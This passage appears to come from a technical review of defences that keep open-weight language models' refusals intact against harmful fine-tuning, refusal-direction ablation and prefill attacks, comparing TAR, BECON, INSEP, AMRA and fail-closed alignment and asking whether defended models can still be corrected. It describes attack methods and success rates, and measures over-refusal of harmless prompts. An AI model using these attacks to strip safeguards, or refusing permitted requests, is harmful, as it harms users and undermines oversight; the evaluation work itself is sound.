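The improvement from CRL is also small enough that chance could explain some of it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. Harm rose in every case, but by varying amounts. The most variable model, a small Llama trained on a set of ordinary instructions, scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a spread equal to CRL's whole improvement of 0.09. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and measured harm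 differently, but an evaluator would want repeated runs before crediting a defence with a gain of this size.

TamperBench's closest result to a measure of learnability is in an appendix, where Hossain and colleagues checked that their implementation of T-Vaccine worked. They applied it to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a new task with some harmful examples mixed in. The model reached 91.2% accuracy on the task, close to the 92.4% reported in the original T-Vaccine paper, and had a harmfulness rate of 7%. The check didn't include an undefended model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much T-Vaccine reduced the model's ability to learn the task.

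T-Vaccine did well here, but its performance collapsed on Llama 3, where the defended model scored about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro. T-Vaccine's developers measured ability on harmless tasks after fine-tuning the model on a task, whereas Hossain and colleagues measured it before any fine-tuning. The two results come from different base models, so neither refutes the other. They suggest that a defence may do well on one measure and very badly on the other, and that evaluators need both.

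MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability, but not for every specialized skill. Hossain and colleagues compared it with other tests across 48 combinations of model and attack. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not track MMLU-Pro scores. A hospital would therefore need its own medical test even to establish a model's utility.

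TamperBench has no test of correctability. Its harmful fine-tuning attacks come closest, because they show that training can remove refusals wholesale. A policy update has to be more precise, so an evaluator needs one set of prompts whose answers should change and another whose answers should not. The toolkit includes XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, but the main experiments don't use it. Even if they did, XSTest would measure how often a model mistakenly refuses now, not how readily training would correct those refusals.

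This omission probably matters little for most of the defences in TamperBench, because if an attacker can train a model's refusals away, a developer can presumably retrain them too. It matters more for a defence that partly works.

### The case of TAR

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-documented defence of that kind. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented it as a way to make safeguards survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The method starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then rehearses attacks on it. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, TAR looks for parameters $\theta$ that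 solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and the expectation averages it over the simulated attacks. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model predicts harmless text badly or its activations on that text have moved far from their starting values. The two $\lambda$ weights set how much each loss counts toward the total.

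Neither loss involves benign fine-tuning, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ applies to the current model, not to a fine-tuned copy. A model that further training could not change would do very well on this objective, because its attacked copy would be as safe as the original and the original would keep its abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues were not trying to build such a model, but their objective does not penalize one.

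TAR's best-known result, resistance to 26 fine-tuning attacks, is about knowledge, not refusal. The attacks tried to restore expert biosecurity knowledge that had been suppressed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Success was measured with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The undefended model answered 70.5% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. After the attacks, models with four other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%, while the TAR model averaged 35.2%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, with 24 attacks each, the TAR model stayed within four points of guessing.

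The refusal test was smaller, with five attacks. After these attacks, 63.9% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also reduced performance before any attack. In the biosecurity experiment, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. In the refusal experiment, the model's conversation rating fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the second loss acceptable because some fairly capable open models score lower than 6.3, but they describe a trade-off between robustness and ability on harmless tasks.

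Hossain and colleagues tested refusal, so their results bear more on TAR's modest claim than on its impressive one. They used a model that TAR's inventors had released. Its worst-case harm was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with the undefended model's 10%. TAR therefore gave some protection, but most harmful requests still succeeded, and an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

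They also found a larger loss of capability before any attack. The TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Formatting explains a little of this gap, since the model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When a language model graded the same responses by their content, the score rose to 0.24, just over half the undefended model's score. The harm score leaves this loss out because the utility limit compares an attacked model only with the same model before the attack.

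Neither group's main results show whether a hospital could still teach this model its diagnosis codes. Tamirisa and colleagues measured harmless ability before any further training. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the model on books, but measured only harm and MMLU-Pro afterwards. Testing whether the model can still learn harmless tasks would be especially informative for TAR, the only one of the five released defences that clearly raised the refusal rate after malicious training. TAR may have done so by resisting training in general, like the invented Model C.

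### What the search for better defences rewards

The TamperBench toolkit can also search for better defence settings. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, on three models. They held the attack constant, using a weak one with few training steps and mostly harmless data. They then tried 30 combinations of defence settings and kept the one that left the least harm after the attack.

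Unlike the search for attacks, this search had no stated limit on lost utility. It could select a combination that preserved the model's refusals, but also one that made the model unresponsive to training or made its answers after training too garbled to count as harmful. In five of six cases, however, the selected settings lowered the MMLU-Pro score less than the default settings did. Booster, for example, lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.08 instead of 0.14.

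That is reassuring about utility, but a model can keep its score on a general test and still learn poorly, as the protected model built by Wang, Li and colleagues did. To catch this, the evaluator could fine-tune the defended model on a harmless task for each combination of defence settings in the search, and reject the combination if the model gained less than, say, 90% of what the undefended model gained. This would add one training run per combination, and testing a policy update as well would add another. Without such a check, improving the search makes it better at finding models that are hard to train as well as models that are well protected.

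### Attack budgets

In the same experiment, scores depended strongly on the attack budget. With tuned settings, Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of that attack, no combination of defence and model scored below 0.82. An evaluator who ran only the weak attack would have concluded that Booster worked.

More data helps the attacker too. When Hossain and colleagues enlarged the harmful dataset for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 64 examples to 3,000, the highest harm scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70, with similar utility. Giving the attacker a wider choice of optimizers made no difference. Evaluators therefore need to test which kinds of additional budget strengthen an attack.

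Researchers don't agree on how to count an attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to a few hundred training steps. The gap is partly due to the different units, because each step uses a batch of examples. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps would cover 4,800. Casper and colleagues also point out that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The time and money an attacker needs would be more useful for judging real protection than either count.

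Chance affects attack scores as well as retention scores. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack three times on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They changed only the random seed, but the harmful scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. RepNoise beat their own method, BECON, with the first seed, which they had used in their original comparison, but lost to it with the other two.

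### Attacks the defence did not expect

An attack budget also includes a choice of methods. None of the nine attacks in TamperBench ablates the refusal direction, and Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried ablation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on two defended versions they had trained themselves. One used TAR, and the other used SEAM, which makes training on harmful data also damage the model's general abilities. On one set of harmful prompts, ablation raised the attack success rate from 13% to 85% for the undefended model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

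These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. With one version picked at random, the success rates were 4% for SEAM and 5% for TAR. With 20 versions, they were 39% and 19%. An evaluator who tried only one version would have judged the two defences about equally strong, although SEAM turned out to be much weaker.

Kuo and colleagues also measured the defended models' utility (how well they followed harmless instructions) and over-refusal (how often they wrongly refused them), and found that the defences generally made the models somewhat less capable.

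SEAM may have another drawback that such tests would miss. It trains the model so that parameter changes that reduce its error on harmful answers also increase its error on harmless ones. A developer who trained the model on the revised overdose rule might therefore damage it as an attacker would, and only a test of a policy update could reveal this as a fault.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found similar weaknesses in three open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its earliest training and one with a self-destructive defence. Harmful responses rose substantially when the attacker manipulated only the prompts or the activations. The paper recommends testing for attacks on prompts, activations and weights before a release. This seems right for any model that relies on refusal, since an attacker will normally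 try the easiest method first.

Defences against one kind of fine-tuning can also fail against a slightly different kind. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* tests four defences on image generators and image classifiers, and one of them on language models as well. Protection weakened substantially when the attacker departed from the setup the defence was designed for. In some cases the defended model relearned the harmful ability as effectively as the original model did. Even defences built to handle a particular departure remained vulnerable to it.

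The same paper names benign adaptability as one of three requirements for a defended model, along with resistance to harmful training and preserved performance on the original task. Its experiments measure only the resistance. Its main score could measure adaptability too. Let $P(M)$ be the performance on a harmful task that an attacker reaches by training the undefended model, and $P(M^*)$ the performance reached by giving the defended model the same training. The score is the relative gap:

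$$G = 100 \times \frac{P(M) - P(M^*)}{P(M)}$$

A defence that halves the attacker's result has a $G$ of 50, and one that makes no difference has a $G$ of 0. If an evaluator also calculated $G$ for a harmless task, it would show how much the defence had reduced the model's ability to learn that task. A selective defence would have a high $G$ on the harmful task and a $G$ near zero on the harmless one, while a defence that blocked all training would have a high $G$ on both. The harmless task would have to be one the model does badly before training, as Rosati, Wehner and colleagues advise.

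In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined attackers they have examined rigorously. Based on several case studies, Qi and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on current durable safeguards. Claims about legitimate users should be equally specific. A paper that reports preserved capabilities should state which harmless task, if any, the researchers taught the model.

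### Coverage of legitimate change

The table lists what each evaluation measures besides attack robustness in its main experiments. It also includes the four immunization conditions of Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, which are a definition rather than a benchmark. These conditions are the only entry with a real test of learnability, and no entry tests correctability.

| Evaluation | Utility | Retention | Learnability | Correctability |
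|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, before and after each attack | Harm after benign fine-tuning, at the most harmful settings found | None, apart from one check without an undefended model | None |
| TAR's own evaluation, by Tamirisa and colleagues | General knowledge and conversation, before any attack | No separate test | None | None |
| Training-free attacks, by Kuo and colleagues | Harmless instructions, including wrongful refusals | None | None | None |
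| *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* | None, though named as a requirement | None | None, though named as a requirement | None |
| Immunization conditions, by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues | Required | None | Optional, with one small demonstration | None |

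## How is refusal that is spread across a model tested?

Ablation takes less compute than most ways of removing refusals from an open-weight model, because it needs no training, but TamperBench leaves it out. Some researchers have defended against it by training a model so that its refusals no longer depend on one feature, and others by making the feature hard to find. They all test their defences by ablating something and counting the refusals that remain, which doesn't measure learnability or correctability.

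### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong call their method fail-closed alignment, after the engineering principle that a safety system should deny access when part of it fails. The method runs the same three steps repeatedly, ten times in the main experiments.

The test begins by searching the current model for a direction that controls refusal. The search starts from the difference-in-means direction and adjusts it by gradient descent so that adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless prompts and ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones. The new direction can't be just a combination of directions from earlier rounds.

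The training program then removes the new direction and all the earlier ones from the model's activations. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions, an activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

With one direction this is ordinary ablation.

Finally, the program retrains the model to refuse harmful prompts while those directions are missing. It minimises

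$$-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful prompt},\, h') \;+\; \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

The first term is large when the model fails to refuse with the directions removed, so training can reduce it only by teaching the model another way to refuse. The second term is computed on harmless prompts with no directions removed, and it grows as the model's predictions $p_\theta$ move away from those of the original model $p_{\theta_0}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much preserving behaviour on harmless prompts counts. The next round searches the retrained model for a direction it now relies on to refuse.

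### Removing ten directions at once

Coalson and Hong took a Llama3-8B model trained this way and removed the first direction, then the first two, and so on. With all ten removed, the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts rose only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model whose training removed only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised it from 0% to 97%. That model had little protection even though several of its directions could trigger refusals when added to harmless prompts. The training therefore has to block all the old directions while the model learns a new one.

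The defended model relies on some of the ten directions more than others. When Coalson and Hong added them one at a time to harmless prompts, three made the model refuse more than 90% of the prompts, and two more made it refuse over 20%. Directions six to ten were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds moved refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a direction cannot capture.

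The test behind the 1% result was also easy in one respect, because the training had included this same removal. A real attacker would search the finished model for a new direction. When Coalson and Hong did that on the defended Llama3-8B, ablating a new difference-in-means direction gave 0% attack success, compared with 92% on the undefended model. Ablating a new optimised direction gave 17%, compared with 93%. On three other defended models, neither kind of direction gave more than 1.5%. Coalson and Hong removed each new direction by itself, so an attacker who removed it together with the ten old ones, or kept searching, might do better than 17%.

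The same Llama3-8B model, though robust to ablation, was also vulnerable to a simpler attack. When the attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer, the model continued with harmful content 84% to 88% of the time. On three of the other four models, this attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. Six attacks that change only the prompt had an average success rate of 1.6% against the method across five models, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% against four competing defences.

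### The cost in mistaken refusals

A model with several ways to refuse might also refuse more harmless prompts by mistake. Coalson and Hong tested for this with 50 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the share that each model answered. Four models had all their parameters retrained, while two had only a low-rank adapter (a small set of added parameters) trained.

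| Model | What the defence trained | Answered, undefended | Answered, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | All parameters | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | All parameters | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | All parameters | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | All parameters | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Adapter | 94% | 96% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Adapter | 94% | 100% |

The losses for Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B are serious, at 13 and 12 prompts out of 50. The smaller changes are a few prompts each and could be chance. On ordinary instructions, which don't resemble harmful requests, compliance fell by at most two points. The competing defences usually did worse on the lookalike prompts, although DeepRefusal answered 60% of them on Llama2-7B.

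Both models that improved used an adapter, and all four that got worse had every parameter retrained. Differences between model families might explain this pattern, but Coalson and Hong also tried an adapter on Gemma2-9B. Its average compliance on lookalike and ordinary prompts rose from 86% to 94%, compared with 99% for the undefended model, and the attack success rate was similar. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from how widely the training changed the model rather than from having several refusal mechanisms.

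Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 on Gemma2-2B increased compliance with harmless prompts from 41% to 95%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer can therefore greatly reduce over-refusal while building the defence, but the hospital's problem arises when someone finds a mistaken refusal in a finished model.

These compliance figures may be somewhat too high. The 200 lookalike prompts in the training data also came from XSTest, so the model had trained on similar examples. Coalson and Hong counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if it avoided the question.

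### Changing how refusals are worded

Developers can also try to spread refusal by changing the training examples instead of removing features as the model trains. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to ablate because most refusals are short and similar. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 harmless examples.

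They then attacked the models with abliteration, a permanent form of ablation that edits the weights so that the model can no longer write the refusal direction into its activations. For each model, they chose the direction that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. They measured refusals on 550 harmful questions and tested general knowledge with MMLU, an easier version of the MMLU-Pro test used in TamperBench.

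| Model | Refusals, before → after ablation | Coherent replies after ablation | MMLU, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, undefended | 100% → 21% | 100% | 47.5% → 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 100% → 93% | 89% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, undefended | 93% → 15% | 100% | 65.6% → 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100% → 91% | 99% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, undefended | 94% → 14% | 100% | 60.9% → 59.6% |
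| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100% → 97% | 96% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

Refusal rates fell by nearly 80 percentage points in the undefended models and by less than 10 in the defended ones. A second automatic judge gave similar results, and its lowest refusal rate for a defended model was 89%. Both judges classified replies only as safe or unsafe, so some of the "refusals" may be garbled or evasive replies. This could matter for Llama-2-7B, where 11% of replies were incoherent after the attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which is a particular concern for a defence that trains a model to give long ethical explanations.

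Part of the effect may come from the opening words. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), the argument starts from the first token of a refusal. When a model trains on a refusal beginning with token $r$, the gradient at its last layer is

$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

where $w_k$ is the model's output vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every training example contributes the same $-w_r$, and the activations tend to move in a common direction. Varied openings contribute different vectors.

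Labunets measured the resulting concentration with stable rank. Let $M$ be a matrix with one row per harmful prompt, holding that prompt's activation minus the average activation for harmless prompts. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values, then

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one direction, and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions. For the opening words themselves, the stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. Forty refusals that all begin the same way have a stable rank of 1, while forty divided equally among eight openings have a stable rank of 8. The activations varied much less than this, with stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3 on the datasets Labunets examined.

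To test whether varied openings make ablation less effective, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings. Labunets stopped each run when the model first refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the versions had similar refusal rates before ablation, and then ablated one direction. With more varied openings, the stable rank of the activations was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals.

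The fine-tuning experiment changed only the refusals, so it is better causal evidence than a comparison between existing models. But it used one small model and one attack. Labunets did not try removing several directions together, and a model with a stable rank of 3 might lose its refusals if an attacker removed the three main directions. Labunets also considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. Varied openings may still help explain why extended refusals succeed, since those begin by describing the topic and so probably start in many different ways.

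### Is refusal entangled with general function?

In the experiment on extended refusals, ablation lowered the MMLU scores of two defended models by about five points, compared with about one point for their undefended versions. The smallest defended model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5, while the undefended version's barely changed. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal has become more intertwined with the rest of the model, so that an attacker can't remove it without damaging the rest.

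Coalson and Hong found a similar pattern when they switched off safety neurons, individual units that matter for responding to harmful prompts but not harmless ones. In three of four undefended models, attack success reached at least 85% before general accuracy had fallen by 8%. In fail-closed models, accuracy generally fell by about 19% before attack success reached that level. In the defended Llama3-8B, attack success reached only 78% even after accuracy had fallen by nearly 25%.

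Entanglement would explain both results, but so would attacks that damage parts of the model unrelated to refusal. When no single direction controls refusal, the attacker's search still returns the best available direction, which may mainly serve other functions. Removing it would damage the model even if refusal and general ability were separate. Likewise, an attacker who has to switch off more neurons to stop refusals will probably damage more of the model. Ablating other directions of similar size from the same defended model would help separate the explanations. If removing a random direction did as much damage, the model would simply be fragile. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

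Their own results also include a counterexample. After ablation, the defended Qwen2.5-3B kept 91% of its refusals and gave coherent replies 99% of the time. It lost only half a point on MMLU, while the undefended version lost 1.6 points. Refusal can therefore survive ablation without much sign of entanglement, at least by these measures. The evidence suggests that entanglement sometimes happens, but it only weakly supports the claim that robustness requires it.

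If refusal shared features with general abilities in the hospital's assistant, a developer who tried to fix the overdose rule by ablating a feature would probably damage other skills. Training on clinical notes could also disturb refusals by accident, because learning the codes would change features that refusals depend on.

Even if a test found entanglement, training might still be able to correct the assistant. Ablation removes a feature for every prompt, whereas a policy update only has to change the response to some of them. Training on clinicians' overdose questions could change which questions activate the refusal features while leaving every feature in place. Only a test of the update itself could show whether having several refusal mechanisms would make this slower. The update might have to suppress each mechanism, since any one that remained active could still cause a refusal. But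 gradient descent adjusts all the active mechanisms together, so the extra training needed might be small.

### Hiding the refusal direction

A model can also pass an ablation test because the attacker removes the wrong direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a defence that works this way, called AMRA. It edits the weights so that layers that would have written a refusal signal instead write a small random vector, the alias. It then adjusts the layers that read this signal to respond to the alias as they did to the original. The refusal behaviour should stay the same, while the usual calculation finds a direction that is less useful to the attacker.

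In Truong's tests on Llama-3-8B, the defence raised the refusal score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8 and lowered MMLU by less than half a point. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the score from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the 7.2 the defended model scored before the attack. It also cut that model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%. Truong attributes this loss to the settings search, which led to larger edits for Gemma, and expects that better settings could reduce it.

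Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. If $p$ is the position of a prompt's activation along that direction, the training reduces

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, p - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, p)^2}{\text{var}_{\text{harmful}}\, p + \text{var}_{\text{harmless}}\, p}$$

This is the squared gap between the two groups relative to their spread. Each training step picks the prompts that are currently easiest to separate and reduces the gap between them. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts, and train the new model to refuse even when an attacker supplies the start of an answer.

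After this training, the refusal direction in a small Llama model separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance. A different direction still separated them almost perfectly, but ablating it did not stop refusals. The model could evidently still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the attacker's usual estimate no longer identified whatever mechanism turned that distinction into a refusal.

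A high refusal rate after ablation doesn't establish that refusal is distributed, because the ablation may have missed a concentrated mechanism. Coalson and Hong provide more direct evidence of distribution by adding and removing individual directions. The difference matters because a single mechanism could fail all at once if an attacker finds a better estimate of its direction.

### The broadest comparison of ablation defences

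Brugere and colleagues also compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth supplies the start of a compliant answer. For most of the weight edits, they trained each defence with three random seeds and ran each attack with three more.

This was needed because none of the earlier ablation defences in their survey had been tested against more than one attack from the ablation family, and the new attacks had mostly been tried on undefended models. Defences and attacks from the same year had typically never been tested against each other.

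The comparison measures harm with a StrongREJECT classifier. It also measures coherence, directness (whether a reply tries to answer the question), over-refusal and MMLU. Brugere and colleagues combine these into one score:

$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\, \text{directness},\, 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

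Taking the minimum prevents good grammar from making up for constant refusals.

The extra measures matter because, as in TamperBench, worse answers lower a model's harm score. The classifier gives low scores to gibberish, changes of subject and vague requests for clarification as well as to correct refusals. On the smallest Llama model, latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to resist harmful changes to its activations, had an average harm score of only 0.003. But the model also refused 86% of harmless test prompts and kept only two-thirds of its MMLU score. Its combined score was

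$$0.997 \times 0.13 \times 0.66 \approx 0.09$$

The undefended model scored 0.38, despite being far easier to attack.

Defences damaged other models in different ways. AMRA reached a harm score of 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question. Representation Rerouting (RR), which redirects a model's activations on harmful prompts, reached 0.011 on Mistral-7B, but only 62% of the replies were coherent. On six of the eight models, at least one defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but only by damaging the model.

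Counting refusal phrases would miss some of this damage. Brugere and colleagues checked 500 replies from a model defended with ART, a method from Kuo and colleagues that trains refusals to survive ablation. In 163 of them, the model evaded the request, typically by saying it didn't understand, and a phrase counter found no refusal. If a clinician got such a reply, the same kind of counter would record it as compliance even though the question went unanswered.

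INSEP had the highest combined score, averaging 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for each of the two closest defences and 0.47 for no defence. When only the most successful attack on each model is counted, INSEP averaged 0.74, ART 0.40 and the undefended models 0.17. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model in at least one case. INSEP's main weakness in ordinary use was on Phi-4, where it refused about 22% of the harmless test prompts.

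The ranking deserves some caution because INSEP's inventors designed the comparison. They ran each competitor with its published default settings. When they gave five of the defences equal searches for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, the best versions of RR, AMRA and ART scored between 0.73 and 0.76. INSEP's best three versions scored between 0.81 and 0.95, so it still led, but by a smaller margin.

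The attacks also suited INSEP in two ways. They estimated the refusal direction mostly from prompts in INSEP's own training pool, although a check on one model with unrelated prompts found similar protection. They also read activations only at the last token of the prompt, where INSEP trains. When an attacker searched the last five positions, worst-case harm on the small Llama model rose to 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions cut this to 0.13, but with greater drawbacks. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. Such a test would be useful because this attack reached 17% on fail-closed Llama3-8B after the simpler estimate had reached 0%. The comparison also leaves out fail-closed alignment and extended refusals.

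### When someone trains the defended model further

The main INSEP comparison leaves out harmful fine-tuning, but an appendix reports one small test of it. Brugere and colleagues trained the defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The defended models then had harm scores between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model, and four of the seven defences did worse than no defence. INSEP scored 0.72, although under the worst ablation attack it had scored only 0.15, compared with 0.83 for the undefended model.

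Brugere and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from the main comparison because it didn't distinguish the defences, which is sensible if the aim is to rank them. But the lack of difference is useful to a developer who wants to correct a model, because it shows that these refusals had become much harder to ablate without becoming noticeably harder to train away. A model that resists ablation therefore doesn't necessarily resist correction.

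The test doesn't show good correctability either. It used one small model and one amount of training, and it removed refusals wholesale, as TamperBench's attacks do. A defence might make a precise change harder even if it does nothing to stop a crude one. The result may not hold for fail-closed alignment or extended refusals, which would need their own tests.

None of the five papers measures whether a defended model can still learn a harmless task or whether its refusals survive that learning, and none tests a policy update on a defended model. Coalson and Hong measure over-refusal and general ability on the finished model before any further training, and Abu Shairah and colleagues measure general ability before and after ablation. The INSEP comparison adds better measures of response quality, but these too apply to the model as released or after an attack. AMRA's survey lists ablation as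 the only attack in its own evaluation and general tests as the only measures of quality. The only earlier evaluation it lists as measuring accuracy on a fine-tuned task is that of Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning rather than ablation.

Labunets came closest to a policy update by teaching a model to refuse chemistry questions it had previously answered. The number of training steps this took varied with the refusal openings, and this count could be a rough measure of how easily a model can be trained to refuse something new. Labunets used the 60% threshold only to make the ablation tests comparable. Labunets did not train the model to answer the chemistry questions again.

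## Does a protected model still learn new tasks and keep its refusals?

Several groups studying harmful fine-tuning have trained their defended models on harmless tasks, which the ablation researchers did not do. These models learn simple tasks about as well as undefended ones, but the results for mathematics are less consistent. None of the tests uses a harmless task close to the subject the model refuses.

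### Mixed and separate designs

In the mixed design, the evaluator builds one training set in which a share $p$ of the examples is harmful and the rest teach a harmless task. After training, the evaluator asks the model malicious questions, and a moderation model classifies each reply as safe or harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of replies classified as harmful. Fine-tuning accuracy is the percentage of the harmless task's test questions that the trained model answers correctly. A good defence keeps the harmful score low and the accuracy high.

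This design imitates a fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and a company trains and hosts the model. A customer might hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, or include some by accident. Because both scores come from the same model, a defence can't score well on both by blocking all training. The invented Model C, which refused the poisoner but barely learned the hospital's codes, would have a low harmful score but also low accuracy.

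An open-weight release is different because a poisoner can train on harmful examples alone, while the hospital's notes should contain none. The mixed scores are also harder to interpret. If the training set has a fixed size, raising $p$ replaces harmless examples with harmful ones, so accuracy may fall because the model had less to learn from. The harmful score also combines the effect of the harmful examples with any weakening of refusals caused by the harmless ones. Training with $p = 0$ measures retention because only the harmless examples can then weaken refusals.

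In the separate design, the evaluator attacks one copy of the defended model and trains another on harmless data. This design fits open weights better, and it lets the evaluator give the attacker a large budget without affecting the results on the harmless task. The risk is that the two budgets don't match. A defence that slowed all learning equally could look selective if the evaluator attacked it for 5 passes over the data but taught it the harmless task for 20.

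### BECON with mixed data

Nguyen and colleagues used both designs to test BECON, their defence that flattens the loss on harmful data and raises its condition number. Most of their mixed experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. Each training set had 1,000 examples, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The harmful score came from 699 malicious questions in 14 categories. They kept the data for building, attacking and testing the defence separate because they had found overlaps in the datasets that earlier papers used.

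The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. Every model in it had first learned to refuse harmful requests, and the model in the top row had no further protection.

| Defence | Harmful score, $p=0$ | Harmful score, $p=0.2$ | Harmful score, $p=0.25$ | GSM8K accuracy, $p=0$ | GSM8K accuracy, $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.05 | 23.94 | 27.85 | 12.23% | 10.90% |
| Lisa | 0.95 | 5.86 | 8.16 | 9.97% | 9.23% |
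| Booster | 1.38 | 9.06 | 13.49 | 16.53% | 16.43% |
| BECON | 1.86 | 3.72 | 7.06 | 15.97% | 15.43% |

When a fifth of the data was harmful, BECON cut the harmful score from 23.94 to 3.72 and raised the share of problems the model solved from 10.90% to 15.43%. An evaluator needs both scores to compare Lisa, which mixes refusal examples into the customer's training, with Booster, which limits the effect of a single harmful training step. Lisa had the lower harmful score, but its model solved far fewer problems.

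BECON led by 3.7 points in accuracy even when the data contained no harmful examples, compared with 4.5 points at $p = 0.2$, so stopping harmful examples from disturbing the mathematics can explain only a small part of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the two parts of BECON separately. The part that raises the condition number lowered the harmful score only to 20.13 by itself, but it raised accuracy to 15.00%, which is most of the full gain.

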